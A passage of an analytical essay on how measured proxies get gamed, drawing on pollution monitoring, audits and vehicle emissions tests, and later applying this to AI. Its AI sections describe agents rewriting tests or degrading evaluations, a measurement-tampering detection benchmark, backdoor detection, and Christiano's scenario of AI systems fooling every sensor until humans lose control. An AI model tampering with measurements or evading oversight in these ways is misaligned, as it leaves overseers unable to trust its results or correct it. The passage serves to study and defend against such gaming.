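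Measuring more often has very different effects under the two schedules. If the regulator measures two days in six instead of one and announces them, the factory runs clean on two days instead of one. If the days are random, the expected fine rises from 1.67 to 3.33, so the factory that saves 3 by polluting goes from polluting every day to never polluting. A smaller increase that left the expected fine below 3 would have had no effect. Real counties are penalized based on long-run averages rather than fined for each dirty reading, so they would probably respond more gradually.

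A secret schedule works like a random one until people discover it. Manheim warns that people work out a hidden metric by seeing what gets rewarded, and that managers who are judged on the results have a reason to leak it. Secrecy is therefore most useful when the measurement changes each time, as exam papers do. Randomisation works for longer, but people may consider it unfair if their reward depends on luck. Another option is to set part of the metric, such as the weight of each component, after everyone has acted. This makes gaming harder, but it delays feedback and makes it possible for whoever chooses the weights to show favouritism.

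By these standards, removing the EPA's calendar from its website is a weak form of secrecy. Anyone with an old copy can work out future monitoring dates by counting forward six days at a time, unless the agency changes the cycle. State and local agencies, which Zou suspects of coordinating the response, still receive the schedule. Polluters may not need the schedule at all. The Inspector General's report describes a company in Texas that obtained air readings from the state every five minutes and, according to a news organisation, used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave one of the same company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

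Zou doubts that measuring on random days would be practical for filter monitors, because technicians and laboratories need notice, and a schedule drawn up in advance could leak to polluters. Measuring more often may be easier. Sites that measured one day in three had a much smaller gap than sites that measured one day in six, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

Technology has since weakened the case for intermittent measurement. By January 2025, a continuous automatic monitor cost about $22,500 a year, compared with $41,200 for a filter monitor. The share of fine-particle sites on intermittent schedules fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023. Continuous monitors remove the predictable gaps between measurement days, but an agency can still switch them off when it expects high pollution.

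### Where the monitors stand

A monitor's location rarely changes and is usually easier to discover than its schedule. Suppose a county has one monitor and ten districts, each with a pollution level of 16, and the limit is 15. If the county reduces pollution by 2 in the monitored district and does nothing elsewhere, it passes with a reading of 14, but its average falls only to 15.8.

Zou cites two studies, by Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009) and by Bento, Freedman and Lang (2015), which found that local governments in areas that broke air-quality rules achieved very local improvements near the monitors that had recorded the violations. Agencies usually place monitors where many people live, so many residents nearby do get cleaner air, but the readings overstate the improvement for everyone else.

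An agency can also put the monitor where the air is clean. Grainger, Schreiber and Chang (2017) used satellite data to examine whether state regulators avoid pollution hotspots when placing monitors. Mu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that states' choices lead to too few readings of high pollution. They also cite research on where states allow polluters to locate, which can affect the readings in the same way.

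Random timing cannot correct a badly placed monitor, because a reading taken on a random day represents all the days at that spot but not conditions in the next district. Adding locations, however, can make the timing of measurements harder to game. Zou found no gap where a one-in-six monitor shared its site with a daily one, and one-in-three sites had a detectable gap only when they were far from daily monitors. If a daily monitor discourages gaming nearby, a regulator that can't afford daily measurement everywhere could spread its daily monitors among the intermittent ones.

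### More inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested more frequent and less predictable measurement in an experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The total sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. The treated plants complied only slightly more often, although the extra inspections should have worked well if plants pollute because nobody is likely to check.

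According to a 2014 version of the paper, treated plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit. They estimated from records of 10,000 dealings between the regulator and plants that the regulator largely reserved costly penalties for such plants.

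In terms of the earlier example, the chance of measurement doubled but the fine for an ordinary violation was close to zero, so a plant at twice the limit could expect little penalty whether it was inspected once or ten times.

The regulator also concentrated its usual inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that these plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from a direct comparison, but it agrees with the weak effect of the random visits.

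Targeted inspections would exaggerate how dirty the average plant is, because the regulator picks plants that it already suspects. Random inspections give a fairer picture of the industry, but inspectors spend most of their time on plants that the regulator will not punish. A mix of the two would probably be best, especially as Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

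Despite the experiment's results, inspectors may still be useful. In Resources for the Future's *Pumping Up Pollution during Government Shutdowns, with Neha Khanna and Ruohao Zhang*, two researchers discuss their finding that American coal plants emitted more during the government shutdown of 2018–19, when regulators were on unpaid leave. Their absence can weaken oversight even of plants that have reason to expect punishment, whereas the extra inspections in Gujarat mostly reached plants that had little reason to expect it.

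## Tying a measurement to the physical system

A good measurement schedule is of little use if someone can write down a different number afterwards. An instrument responds to a physical state, a person or computer records the instrument's output, and an organisation turns the records into the published number that earns the reward. At each step, someone may be able to change the number without changing the state.

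The managers of a power station that has to limit the sulphur dioxide in its exhaust gas could game the measurement in several ways. They could send more of the gas through a chimney that has no sensor, set the sensor to read low, delete the worst hours from the log, or report a lower average. Reporting a lower average takes almost no effort, while using another chimney requires spare equipment and leaves traces that an inspector could find. A reading is well grounded when even the easiest way to game it is hard to carry out.

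Gaming pays when it costs less than real improvement and less than admitting failure. Its cost is

cost of falsifying = effort of changing the number + chance of detection × penalty for falsifying

Suppose that cleaning the gas costs 10, missing the standard brings a penalty of 12, and changing the log takes effort worth 0.1 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 20. Falsifying then costs 2.1 on average, so a manager who cares only about money will do it. To deter this, a regulator could search harder, raise the penalty for falsifying, or install equipment that makes a false reading cost more than 10 to produce. The relative size of the two penalties also matters. If a manager caught falsifying paid only 5 instead of the 12 for missing the standard, falsifying would be the cheapest option even if the regulator detected it every time.

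### Digging up village roads in Java

Olken (2006), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared the written accounts of road projects in 608 Indonesian villages with the things they described. Each village had public money, typically about $8,800, to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for all the money. Anyone who took money from the project therefore had to report inflated prices, materials that never reached the road, or wages that nobody received.

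After construction, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places in each road and measured the thickness of the layers. They multiplied this by the road's length and width to get the quantity of each material. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Nobody had told the villages that the engineers would come, so this was a held-out measurement.

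Some material disappears even when nobody steals it, for instance because sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, Olken had four 60-metre test roads built, measured the materials in the delivery trucks, and sent engineers to dig up the finished roads between a week and a year later. If a road built without theft loses a tenth of its sand, then a village that reports 100 cubic metres and has 90 in the ground shows no evidence of theft. An error in this allowance would change the estimated level of theft, but it would hardly affect a comparison between two groups of villages.

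In villages that faced the usual 4 per cent chance of a government audit, Olken put missing spending at 27.7 per cent, measured as a difference in logarithms, which means that these villages reported about 32 per cent more spending than the engineers could find. Olken told other villages, chosen at random, before construction began that government auditors would certainly come. Missing spending was about 8 points lower there, though the difference is 4.8 points in one version of the analysis.

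Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to have an audit. The auditors inspected the roads as well as the accounts, but most of their findings concerned paperwork. They reported faulty tendering in 38 per cent of villages and incomplete receipts in 17 per cent, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. As with the extra inspections in Gujarat, the chance of a check rose much more than the chance of a serious penalty. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Even so, Olken estimates that the audits were worth their cost, partly because each dollar of missing materials reduces the road's value by $3.41, since the road wears out sooner.

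Nearly all the missing money was in the quantities rather than the prices. Anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but checking how much of it is in a finished road requires digging. In related work, Olken found that villagers suspected more corruption where prices were inflated, but not where materials were missing, so their opinions would have been a poor substitute for the core samples.

The audits may also have shifted some gaming to hiring, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely, compared with an average of 30 per cent. Olken leans towards seeing these jobs as a substitute for theft, but admits that officials who expected an audit may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

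### Laboratory tests and fuel meters

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The target is lower emissions on the road, and the proxy is the result of a laboratory test. The laboratory measures a car's actual exhaust, so the reading is physical, but it describes the car on a standard test rather than in ordinary traffic.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, measure the difference as a share of the official value:

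gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

For years before 2021, researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) rely on a German website where drivers log the fuel they buy and the distance they drive. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records the total fuel burned and distance covered over the car's life.

| Cars registered in | Official test | Source of real-world data | Gap |
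|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old laboratory test | Drivers' logs | 4% |
| 2016 | Old laboratory test | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | New laboratory test | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2021–2023 | New laboratory test | Drivers' logs | 11–12% |
| 2021 | New laboratory test | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New laboratory test | Fuel meters | 19% |

These figures leave out plug-in hybrids, and the 8 per cent comes from an earlier ICCT study with a slightly different method.

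The gap probably grew to 37 per cent because manufacturers, who were rewarded for test results, improved their cars more under test conditions than on the road. Changes in driving may have contributed, but random laboratory error could not have raised the gap that far. The new test, introduced from 2017, is closer to normal driving and removed most of the gap, which has since begun to grow again.

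The official values still come from laboratory tests. National authorities must also check them by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission, but the limits on manufacturers are based on the official values, not on fuel meter readings.

Both sources of real-world data show the gap growing, but they give different sizes for it. Díaz and colleagues think the website's figures are too low because most of its users drive their own cars rather than company cars. In one of their main results, they estimate that official emissions fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023 while real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Without fully electric cars, the figures are 16 per cent and 1 per cent. But their real-world estimate for 2018 uses the drivers' logs from the website, and the one for 2023 uses the meters. If the logs understated emissions by as much in 2018 as they did later,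 real emissions would have fallen by roughly 20 per cent, or 7 per cent without fully electric cars. The official figures would still exaggerate the improvement, but by less.

### An assumption inside the official figure

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on a petrol or diesel engine. Their official figure depends on the *utility factor*, the share of distance that regulators assume people drive on electricity. In simplified form,

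official emissions = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions when running on the engine

Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If regulators assume that it runs on the battery for 80 per cent of its distance, the official figure is 30 grams. If drivers use the battery for only 30 per cent, the car really emits 105 grams, three and a half times as much, even though the laboratory measured the engine perfectly. The error comes from an assumption about drivers' behaviour, which a laboratory test can't check.

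The gap measured by the meters was 265 per cent for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021. For those registered in 2023 it was 401 per cent, which means the metered value was about five times the official one. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study of 7.7 million cars by the Commission's research centre, confirms that the electric share is the main reason emissions vary so much between these cars.

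The latest figures show a wider gap. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports meter data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024. They emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24 grams. T&E campaigns for cleaner transport, but the data come from the European Environment Agency (EEA). The ratio rose from five to six mostly because the official figure fell from 28 grams to 24, while real emissions rose from 138 to 145. On the road, plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 per cent less than conventional cars.

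EU law requires the Commission to track this gap. Manufacturers and national governments report the meter readings every year, and the EEA has published results for 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. By the end of 2026, the Commission must also assess whether it could stop the gap from growing by using the readings to adjust each manufacturer's emissions from 2030.

Regulators had planned to lower the assumed electric share again. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that on 28 November 2026 the Commission proposed to postpone this change to 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. After that, it would update the share regularly from real driving data. The proposal is not yet final. Better measurement has exposed the gap, but regulators have only partly changed the number they reward.

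Fuel-meter data also have weaknesses. Manufacturers collect most of the readings, either wirelessly or when a car comes in for service, so older cars are more likely to appear in the data. The readings that Díaz and colleagues analysed cover about 42 per cent of the non-electric cars registered in 2021 but only 13 per cent of those registered in 2023. Another weakness is that the car's own software calculates the fuel used. When the ICCT checked trucks against a separate flow meter, the on-board figures were about 3.5 per cent too low, and only the manufacturers could see how the software produced them. If the readings from cars were too low by the same proportion, the true gap for conventional cars in 2023 would be about 23 per cent instead of 19, a small correction compared with the gap for plug-in hybrids.

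Manufacturers currently gain little from low meter readings, because the readings do not count towards the emissions limits. If the Commission starts using them to adjust manufacturers' emissions figures, the readings will become part of the proxy and no longer be a held-out measurement. A reading a few per cent lower could then be worth a lot of money, and regulators would have more reason to check the meters against fuel purchases or separate flow meters.

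### Air readings that local officials no longer handle

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality but relied on local governments for the data. Local environmental bureaus collected the readings and passed them on without independent checks, so they could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. From about 2012, the government connected the monitors in Chinese cities to a system that sends readings to the central authorities and the public in real time. The instruments still measured one important pollutant the same way.

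In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) studied 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the instruments and method for measuring it stayed the same. At each station they compared readings just before and after the city's switch to automatic reporting.

Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 per cent of the average level after the switch. Neither a satellite measure of haze nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump, so the increase came from a change in reporting rather than in air quality.

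Two innocent explanations for the jump fit the evidence poorly. The new system required at least 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this change could not account for the jump. Cities could also switch before their official deadline and might have picked a convenient time, but the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched exactly on the deadline.

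Other pollutants provide a comparison. The same officials handled those readings but had less reason to change them, because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. After the switch, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

Under-reporting also varied by city. Of the 74 cities with suitable data, 33 had a statistically clear jump, and in 12 the estimate exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more, so the reports distorted comparisons between cities as well as the overall level.

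The jump in reported PM10 measures the change around the date of the switch to automated monitoring, which may differ from the average error in earlier years. To estimate that average, Greenstone and colleagues trained a model to predict PM10 from satellite and weather data after automation, then applied it to the earlier period. By this estimate, true levels were about 29 per cent higher than the reported ones. Residents had been relying on the same false figures. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, although publicity about pollution also increased then and may explain part of the rise.

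Automatic transmission makes the record harder to alter, but it doesn't stop people from tampering with the air around the sensor. Greenstone and colleagues mention media reports of people spraying water in front of monitors, which leaves the electronic record intact.

### Chimney monitors against satellites

Automatic monitors can still give doubtful results when the people whose emissions they measure also control them. From the end of 2013, many Chinese coal power plants had to upload hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys. In July 2014, the government tightened the limit on sulphur dioxide in exhaust gas from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions".

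Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors' readings with sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. They averaged the satellite data over a 35-kilometre circle around each plant. Since the satellite can't separate one chimney's gas from another's, they used only 35 plants, each with at least half of the coal power capacity in its circle.

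| New limit | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −28% | −19% |
| 50 | −40% | No clear change |

(The paper gives the declines as 32.5, 20.8 and 51 per cent because it reads changes in logarithms directly as percentages.)

Under the looser limit, readings from the two instruments roughly match, and they match more closely when other plants interfere less. Among plants with at least 70 per cent of the local capacity, both readings fell by about 24 per cent. Under the strictest limit, the monitors recorded the largest fall, but the satellite recorded none.

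Karplus and colleagues consider falsification plausible. Complying with the strict limit was expensive, and the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for breaking the standard, the dangerous arrangement described at the start of this section. Plants in the key regions, but not elsewhere, also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data.

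The evidence is weaker than the contrast in the table suggests. Judging by the number of monthly observations, the result for key regions comes from only about seven plants, and the satellite data are compatible with a fall of up to about 17 per cent. Plants there also reported breaking the new limit in roughly half of all hours, and managers who could falsify freely would presumably have reported better figures.

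The two readings could have diverged without anyone falsifying data. Some boilers had no monitor, so a plant could move production to them. The monitors also record the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas, not the total amount released. If a plant halves the concentration but produces twice as much gas, it emits as much as before, even though its monitor correctly shows a lower concentration. Karplus and colleagues adjust for differences between plants and years, but that would not remove the effect of a change in output that coincided with the deadline.

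Increased pollution from nearby factories could also have hidden a real decline. A check found no significant rise in emissions from factories within 35 kilometres, but the data came from the same monitoring system, so the check is only as reliable as the chimney monitors whose accuracy is in question.

### Copies and independent routes

Ten identical sensors protect against the failure of one, but much less against a design fault they share or an official who edits the file that all ten feed into. A second instrument that works on a different principle can help more, even if it is less precise.

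Suppose that a sensor has an error variance of 1, and that copies of it have errors with a correlation of 0.9. By the earlier formula, averaging any number of copies leaves a variance of at least 0.9. Now add one independent instrument to the original sensor instead, with errors twice as large and so a variance of 4. Weighting each reading by its precision gives a combined variance of

1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

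One poor but independent instrument therefore improves the estimate more than an unlimited number of good copies.

Independent measurements are also harder to falsify. Someone who controls a city's record can change ten readings as easily as one, but would need to clean the air to change what a satellite measures. Satellite readings are too coarse to show whether a single chimney meets its limit, but they can show where to send an inspector. Zou used satellites similarly to find gaps around American monitors. China's automated network makes a cheaper comparison by raising an alert when neighbouring stations' readings differ. This can expose one altered station, but it will miss a change that affects all the neighbours equally.

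Two methods of measuring the same quantity can check each other only at the steps they do not share. Drivers' fuel logs and on-board meters measure fuel differently, but CO2 estimates from both use the same standard factor to convert fuel to emissions, so comparing them would not reveal an error in that factor. A regulator who wants an independent check should first find out which step is most likely to fail, then choose an instrument that does not depend on it.

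### When the target leaves little physical trace

Some of what people want from a project can't be physically measured. Engineers could measure the gravel in the Javanese roads but not the days of work spent building them, so Olken estimated labour from the amount of each task, assumptions about how much a worker does in a day, and interviews about which tasks had been voluntary. An official could ask villagers to work for free and bill the project for their wages, and the road would still be sound.

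In this case, the people with the best evidence had a personal stake. In some villages, Olken's team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project officials explained their spending. Missing labour spending fell by 14 to 19 points, but missing spending on materials did not fall. Olken argues that workers came to defend their own wages, whereas missing gravel harmed everyone a little and gave no one a strong reason to complain.

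Human reports also pass through a chain of steps that can be easy to interfere with. Olken's team gave some villages anonymous comment forms along with the invitations. Missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 points when schools distributed the forms, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads did, and the comments were more favourable. The heads had apparently given the forms to people likely to approve of the project, so they could improve the result without altering any answers.

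## When the optimiser alters the measurements

*Measurement tampering* means changing what the instruments report instead of the thing they should measure. A coding agent tampers if it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. An optimiser can also neglect unmeasured work without tampering, as the English hospital did when it cancelled follow-up eye appointments.

Measuring a neglected part of a job gives the optimiser a reason to attend to it. But an optimiser that can alter measurements may alter the new one too, so the benefit of adding a measurement depends on whether the optimiser can tamper with the new instrument.

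### When degrading an evaluation pays

The theorem on neglected aspects assumes that the evaluation is fixed. Wang and Huang conjecture that an agent above some threshold of capability would degrade the evaluation. It would stop putting all its resources into the work and use some to make its output harder to assess. They exclude changes to the evaluator's code, so this is milder than rewriting the tests, but the same reasoning applies to any way of disabling a measurement that takes resources.

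They argue that an agent with few resources gains a lot from each extra unit of effort on the work itself and has none to spare for weakening the evaluation. As its resources grow, that gain shrinks, until weakening the evaluation brings a better return. The threshold is the point where an extra unit of effort brings the same return from either.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that they have not proved this in general, because they have not shown that the net benefit of degradation rises steadily with capability. The returns could therefore cross more than once. Their argument also has a gap that they do not mention. If each measured aspect carries a fixed reward, an agent in their model has no reason to disable a measurement, because it would lose that reward.

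The incentive appears if the total reward stays the same however few aspects count towards it. Suppose the optimiser in the earlier example, with four equally valuable aspects, 100 units of effort and a λ of 0.9, can disable two of the four measurements without giving anything up. Its payoff is the output on each aspect multiplied by that aspect's effective weight.

| Situation | Optimiser's payoff | True value |
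|---|---|---|
| Four aspects measured, reward of 1 each | 20 | 20 |
| Two measured, reward of 1 each | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| Two measured, reward of 2 each | 26.9 | 14.9 |

Now suppose that disabling the two measurements takes 10 units of effort. In the last case, disabling them is worthwhile for the optimiser only if it has more than about 22 units, so there is a threshold, as Wang and Huang conjecture. Just above this threshold, true value drops from 9.5 to 5.2, and it does not recover until the optimiser has about 50 units. Wang and Huang call such a range, in which a more capable agent produces worse results, a "capability trap".

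The example shows that the conjecture can hold, but the cost of 10 units is invented. If better physical grounding raised that cost to 50, the threshold would rise from 22 units to about 112. Wang and Huang also assume that the evaluation's effective coverage never improves as agents become more capable, because complex work is harder to assess. That is plausible for a fixed evaluation, but developers can improve their evaluations along with their agents.

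### Outvoting corrupted sensors

Control engineers have worked out how much redundancy a defender needs when an attacker can falsify some sensors. Suppose three thermometers in a tank read 20, 20 and 35 degrees, and the operator knows that at most one reading is false. The temperature must be 20, because if it were 35, two readings would be false. With only two thermometers, reading 20 and 35, the operator could not tell which was right. With five, the operator could work out the temperature even if two readings were false.

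*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the system's state changes according to known linear rules, that uncorrupted sensors are exact, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout but can make them show anything. A system is *observable* if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) states the condition in terms of observability: an operator can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system would still be observable after losing any 2s of its sensors.

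The number is 2s rather than s because the operator doesn't know which sensors are false. Suppose two different states could both explain the readings, each assuming that a different set of s sensors is false. The readings from the sensors outside both sets must then fit both states. If those readings are enough to determine the state, they cannot fit two different states, so only one state can explain all the readings.

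The condition can never hold when half or more of the sensors are corrupt, so an operator can tolerate at most 1 corrupt sensor in 3, 2 in 5 or 49 in 100. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems of this kind reach this maximum, but some simple ones don't. One example is a car moving at a constant speed, with two position sensors and one speed sensor. If the position sensors always differ by 5 metres, the speed sensor agrees equally well with both, and nobody can tell which is false. A third position sensor would show which one is false, and the car would not need the speed sensor because successive positions also give its speed.

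Taking more readings cannot make up for having too few sensors. Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of corrupt sensors an operator can tolerate stops rising once there are as many readings over time as there are variables in the state (two for the car). *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) addresses the further problem that real sensors are noisy. Noise makes exact recovery impossible, and thermometers accurate only to within a degree could not expose a false shift of half a degree.

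A more serious limitation is that s counts corrupted sensors, not attackers. Suppose an intruder breaks into the computer that collects readings from all five thermometers and changes three of the readings, so the operator sees 20, 20, 35, 35 and 35. A majority vote then picks the false temperature. Adding sensors would not help if the intruder still controlled 60 per cent of them.

The operator can't tell from the readings alone that the limit has been exceeded, because these five would look the same if the two lower ones were false. The operator needs some other reason to believe that at most two are corrupt, such as knowing who has access to each instrument and its records.

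### Who employs the measurer

A company can influence a reading without touching the instrument if it employs the person who takes the reading. In Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known to be strict could expect to lose customers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors had probably not taken all the required measurements.

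In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants, half of them chosen at random to receive it. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning.
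- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Near the end, the same colleges also checked plants under the old system. Nobody used those results to reward or punish the auditors, so the checks were a held-out measurement.

The table shows readings of particulate matter from the plants' boiler chimneys. "Just below the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Independent readings just below the limit |
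|---|---|---|
| Plants choose and pay auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Assigned auditors, central fund | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as above the limit, but 59 per cent were above it in the independent readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a better choice of auditors cannot explain the whole improvement.

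Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this is weaker evidence because every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, random checks would do less good if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

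More audits of the old kind would probably have achieved little. A plant that hired three auditors could have bought three favourable reports, and their agreement would have made the false result more convincing.

### When all the measurements agree

Redundant measurements give no protection when all of them are false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to test whether AI developers could detect such cases. Each example in the data has a text describing a situation, several yes-or-no measurements, and a true outcome withheld from the detector during training.

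The cases are divided into a *trusted set*, simple enough for people to be sure that nobody has tampered with the measurements, and a broader *untrusted set*, where the measurements may be wrong. Roger and colleagues imagine a developer who first trains an AI system to imitate people, when its behaviour is still easy to understand, and then trains it with rewards, which may make its behaviour harder to follow.

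A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones when every measurement is positive in both cases. Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | What the detector must establish | Measurements | Trusted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a simulated diamond is still there after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and a printed description of the contents | Programs made only of simple actions |
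| Generated stories | Whether an AI system in a story will really meet its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | A narrower range of simply written stories |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | Three features that an edited version should have if it does | Edits that do not imitate those features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Programs of up to four lines |

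Most of the methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict them well, the model may have to compute whether the diamond is really there, and its internal activity would then contain the answer. The researchers then train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input.

One of the probes learns to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, such as when someone fakes the footage from one of two cameras but not the other. Roger and colleagues hope that a probe trained on these failed attempts at tampering will also recognise successful ones. Another method relies on faked successes differing more from the trusted cases, in how the model processes them, than real successes do.

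The results were mixed. On the stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. The probe also beat the simple methods on the text properties. On the programs, no method did significantly better than the simplest ones. On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple ones. The paper's results section reports that none of the four came close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but its summary reports that all four did.

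The programs are a poor test of tampering in any case, because a wrong program that passes an incomplete set of tests has exploited a gap in their coverage without altering them. Roger and colleagues also concede that failed tampering attempts leave no strong evidence in the program and text datasets, although their best method was designed to use such evidence. Their most important caveat is that the data were fixed and no AI system was under pressure to avoid detection. Good scores would therefore have been weak evidence of how a detector would perform once it became part of the reward.

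Later research has tried to establish when comparison with trusted cases should work. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) derives a condition based on how training on each example would change a model. Roughly, detection succeeds when the changes from normal new examples resemble those from trusted examples more closely than the changes from abnormal examples do. Experiments with *backdoors*, hidden triggers deliberately planted in a model, fitted this condition. In the directions that affect the model most, normal examples tended to resemble the trusted ones, while triggered examples showed almost no resemblance.

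Measurement tampering could be harder to detect than a backdoor, because an AI system that really succeeds by an unfamiliar method may, like one that tampers, look unlike anything in the trusted set. A detector that flagged every such case would reject the work people most wanted from the system. Even a perfect detector would be limited because, as Roger and colleagues point out, overseers can use only measurements that arrive soon after an action and concern something concrete. They could check whether a power plant had produced electricity, but perhaps not whether research would prove useful years later.

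### Christiano's scenario

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined what might happen if a whole society relied on adding sensors. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems do a growing share of the world's work, and people train them to achieve results that look good, but some of these results turn out to be bad. For example, a system knowingly invests in a Ponzi scheme because the profits look real until the scheme collapses.

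People in the story take these failures seriously and respond with better sensors, more checks and better ways of rewarding the systems, but nobody finds a more fundamental solution. Each repair makes it harder for the systems to fool people, but AI work keeps growing relative to human work, and the extra measurement eventually stops being enough. The systems become able to make all the sensors give misleading readings at once, people can no longer tell a good world from one that only appears good, and by then they are dead or have lost control.

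Christiano's story assumes that aligning AI is harder than he expected and that society handles it more competently. He put the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, and did not offer it as the most likely future.

Readers asked why none of the AI inspectors would earn a reward by exposing the others. Christiano replied that people would train some systems to explain risks to them, which would work as long as people could understand the explanations. The story therefore works only if the plans do not look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every potential problem. Christiano agreed that this made the story more pessimistic than the future that seemed most likely.

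Others asked why researchers in the story do not use AI to improve their alignment methods. Christiano answered that they do, but that it might not change the outcome. In reality, he expected AI systems to have more time to help solve the problem before events became incomprehensible. Some readers thought that society would respond less competently than in the story, or that something else, such as war or AI-powered propaganda, would go wrong first. These objections make the story less likely as a forecast, but they do not show that the sensors can be trusted.

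The objection about inspectors is the strongest, because checking a specific accusation can be much easier than discovering the problem. The engineers in Gujarat could test an auditor's claim by taking one reading themselves. But people have to judge the AI inspectors, and if they reward accusations that merely sound convincing, the inspectors become another proxy that can diverge from the target.

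In such a world, the redundancy condition suggests watching whether AI systems build, install and read most of the sensors. If they do, adding more such sensors gives people no guarantee.

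## How long it takes to notice a growing gap

A growing gap between proxy and target takes time to detect, even with unbiased readings of the target, because readings vary by chance. *Onset* is when the gap begins to grow, and *detection delay* is the time from onset to a justified alarm.

Take an invented hospital that treats 1,000 emergency patients a week and reports the share it sees within four hours. An outside body asks 100 of those patients how long they waited. The number to watch is

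difference = reported share − surveyed share

Some patients misremember, so the difference averages 5 points even when nobody is gaming. It varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 4 points, about what a sample of 100 would produce. When staff start altering some records, the average rises to 7 points. This 2-point shift is half a standard deviation, far too small to detect in any one week.

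The survey's 5-point bias doesn't matter here because a constant bias becomes part of the baseline, and only a change in the difference counts as evidence.

### The cumulative-sum test

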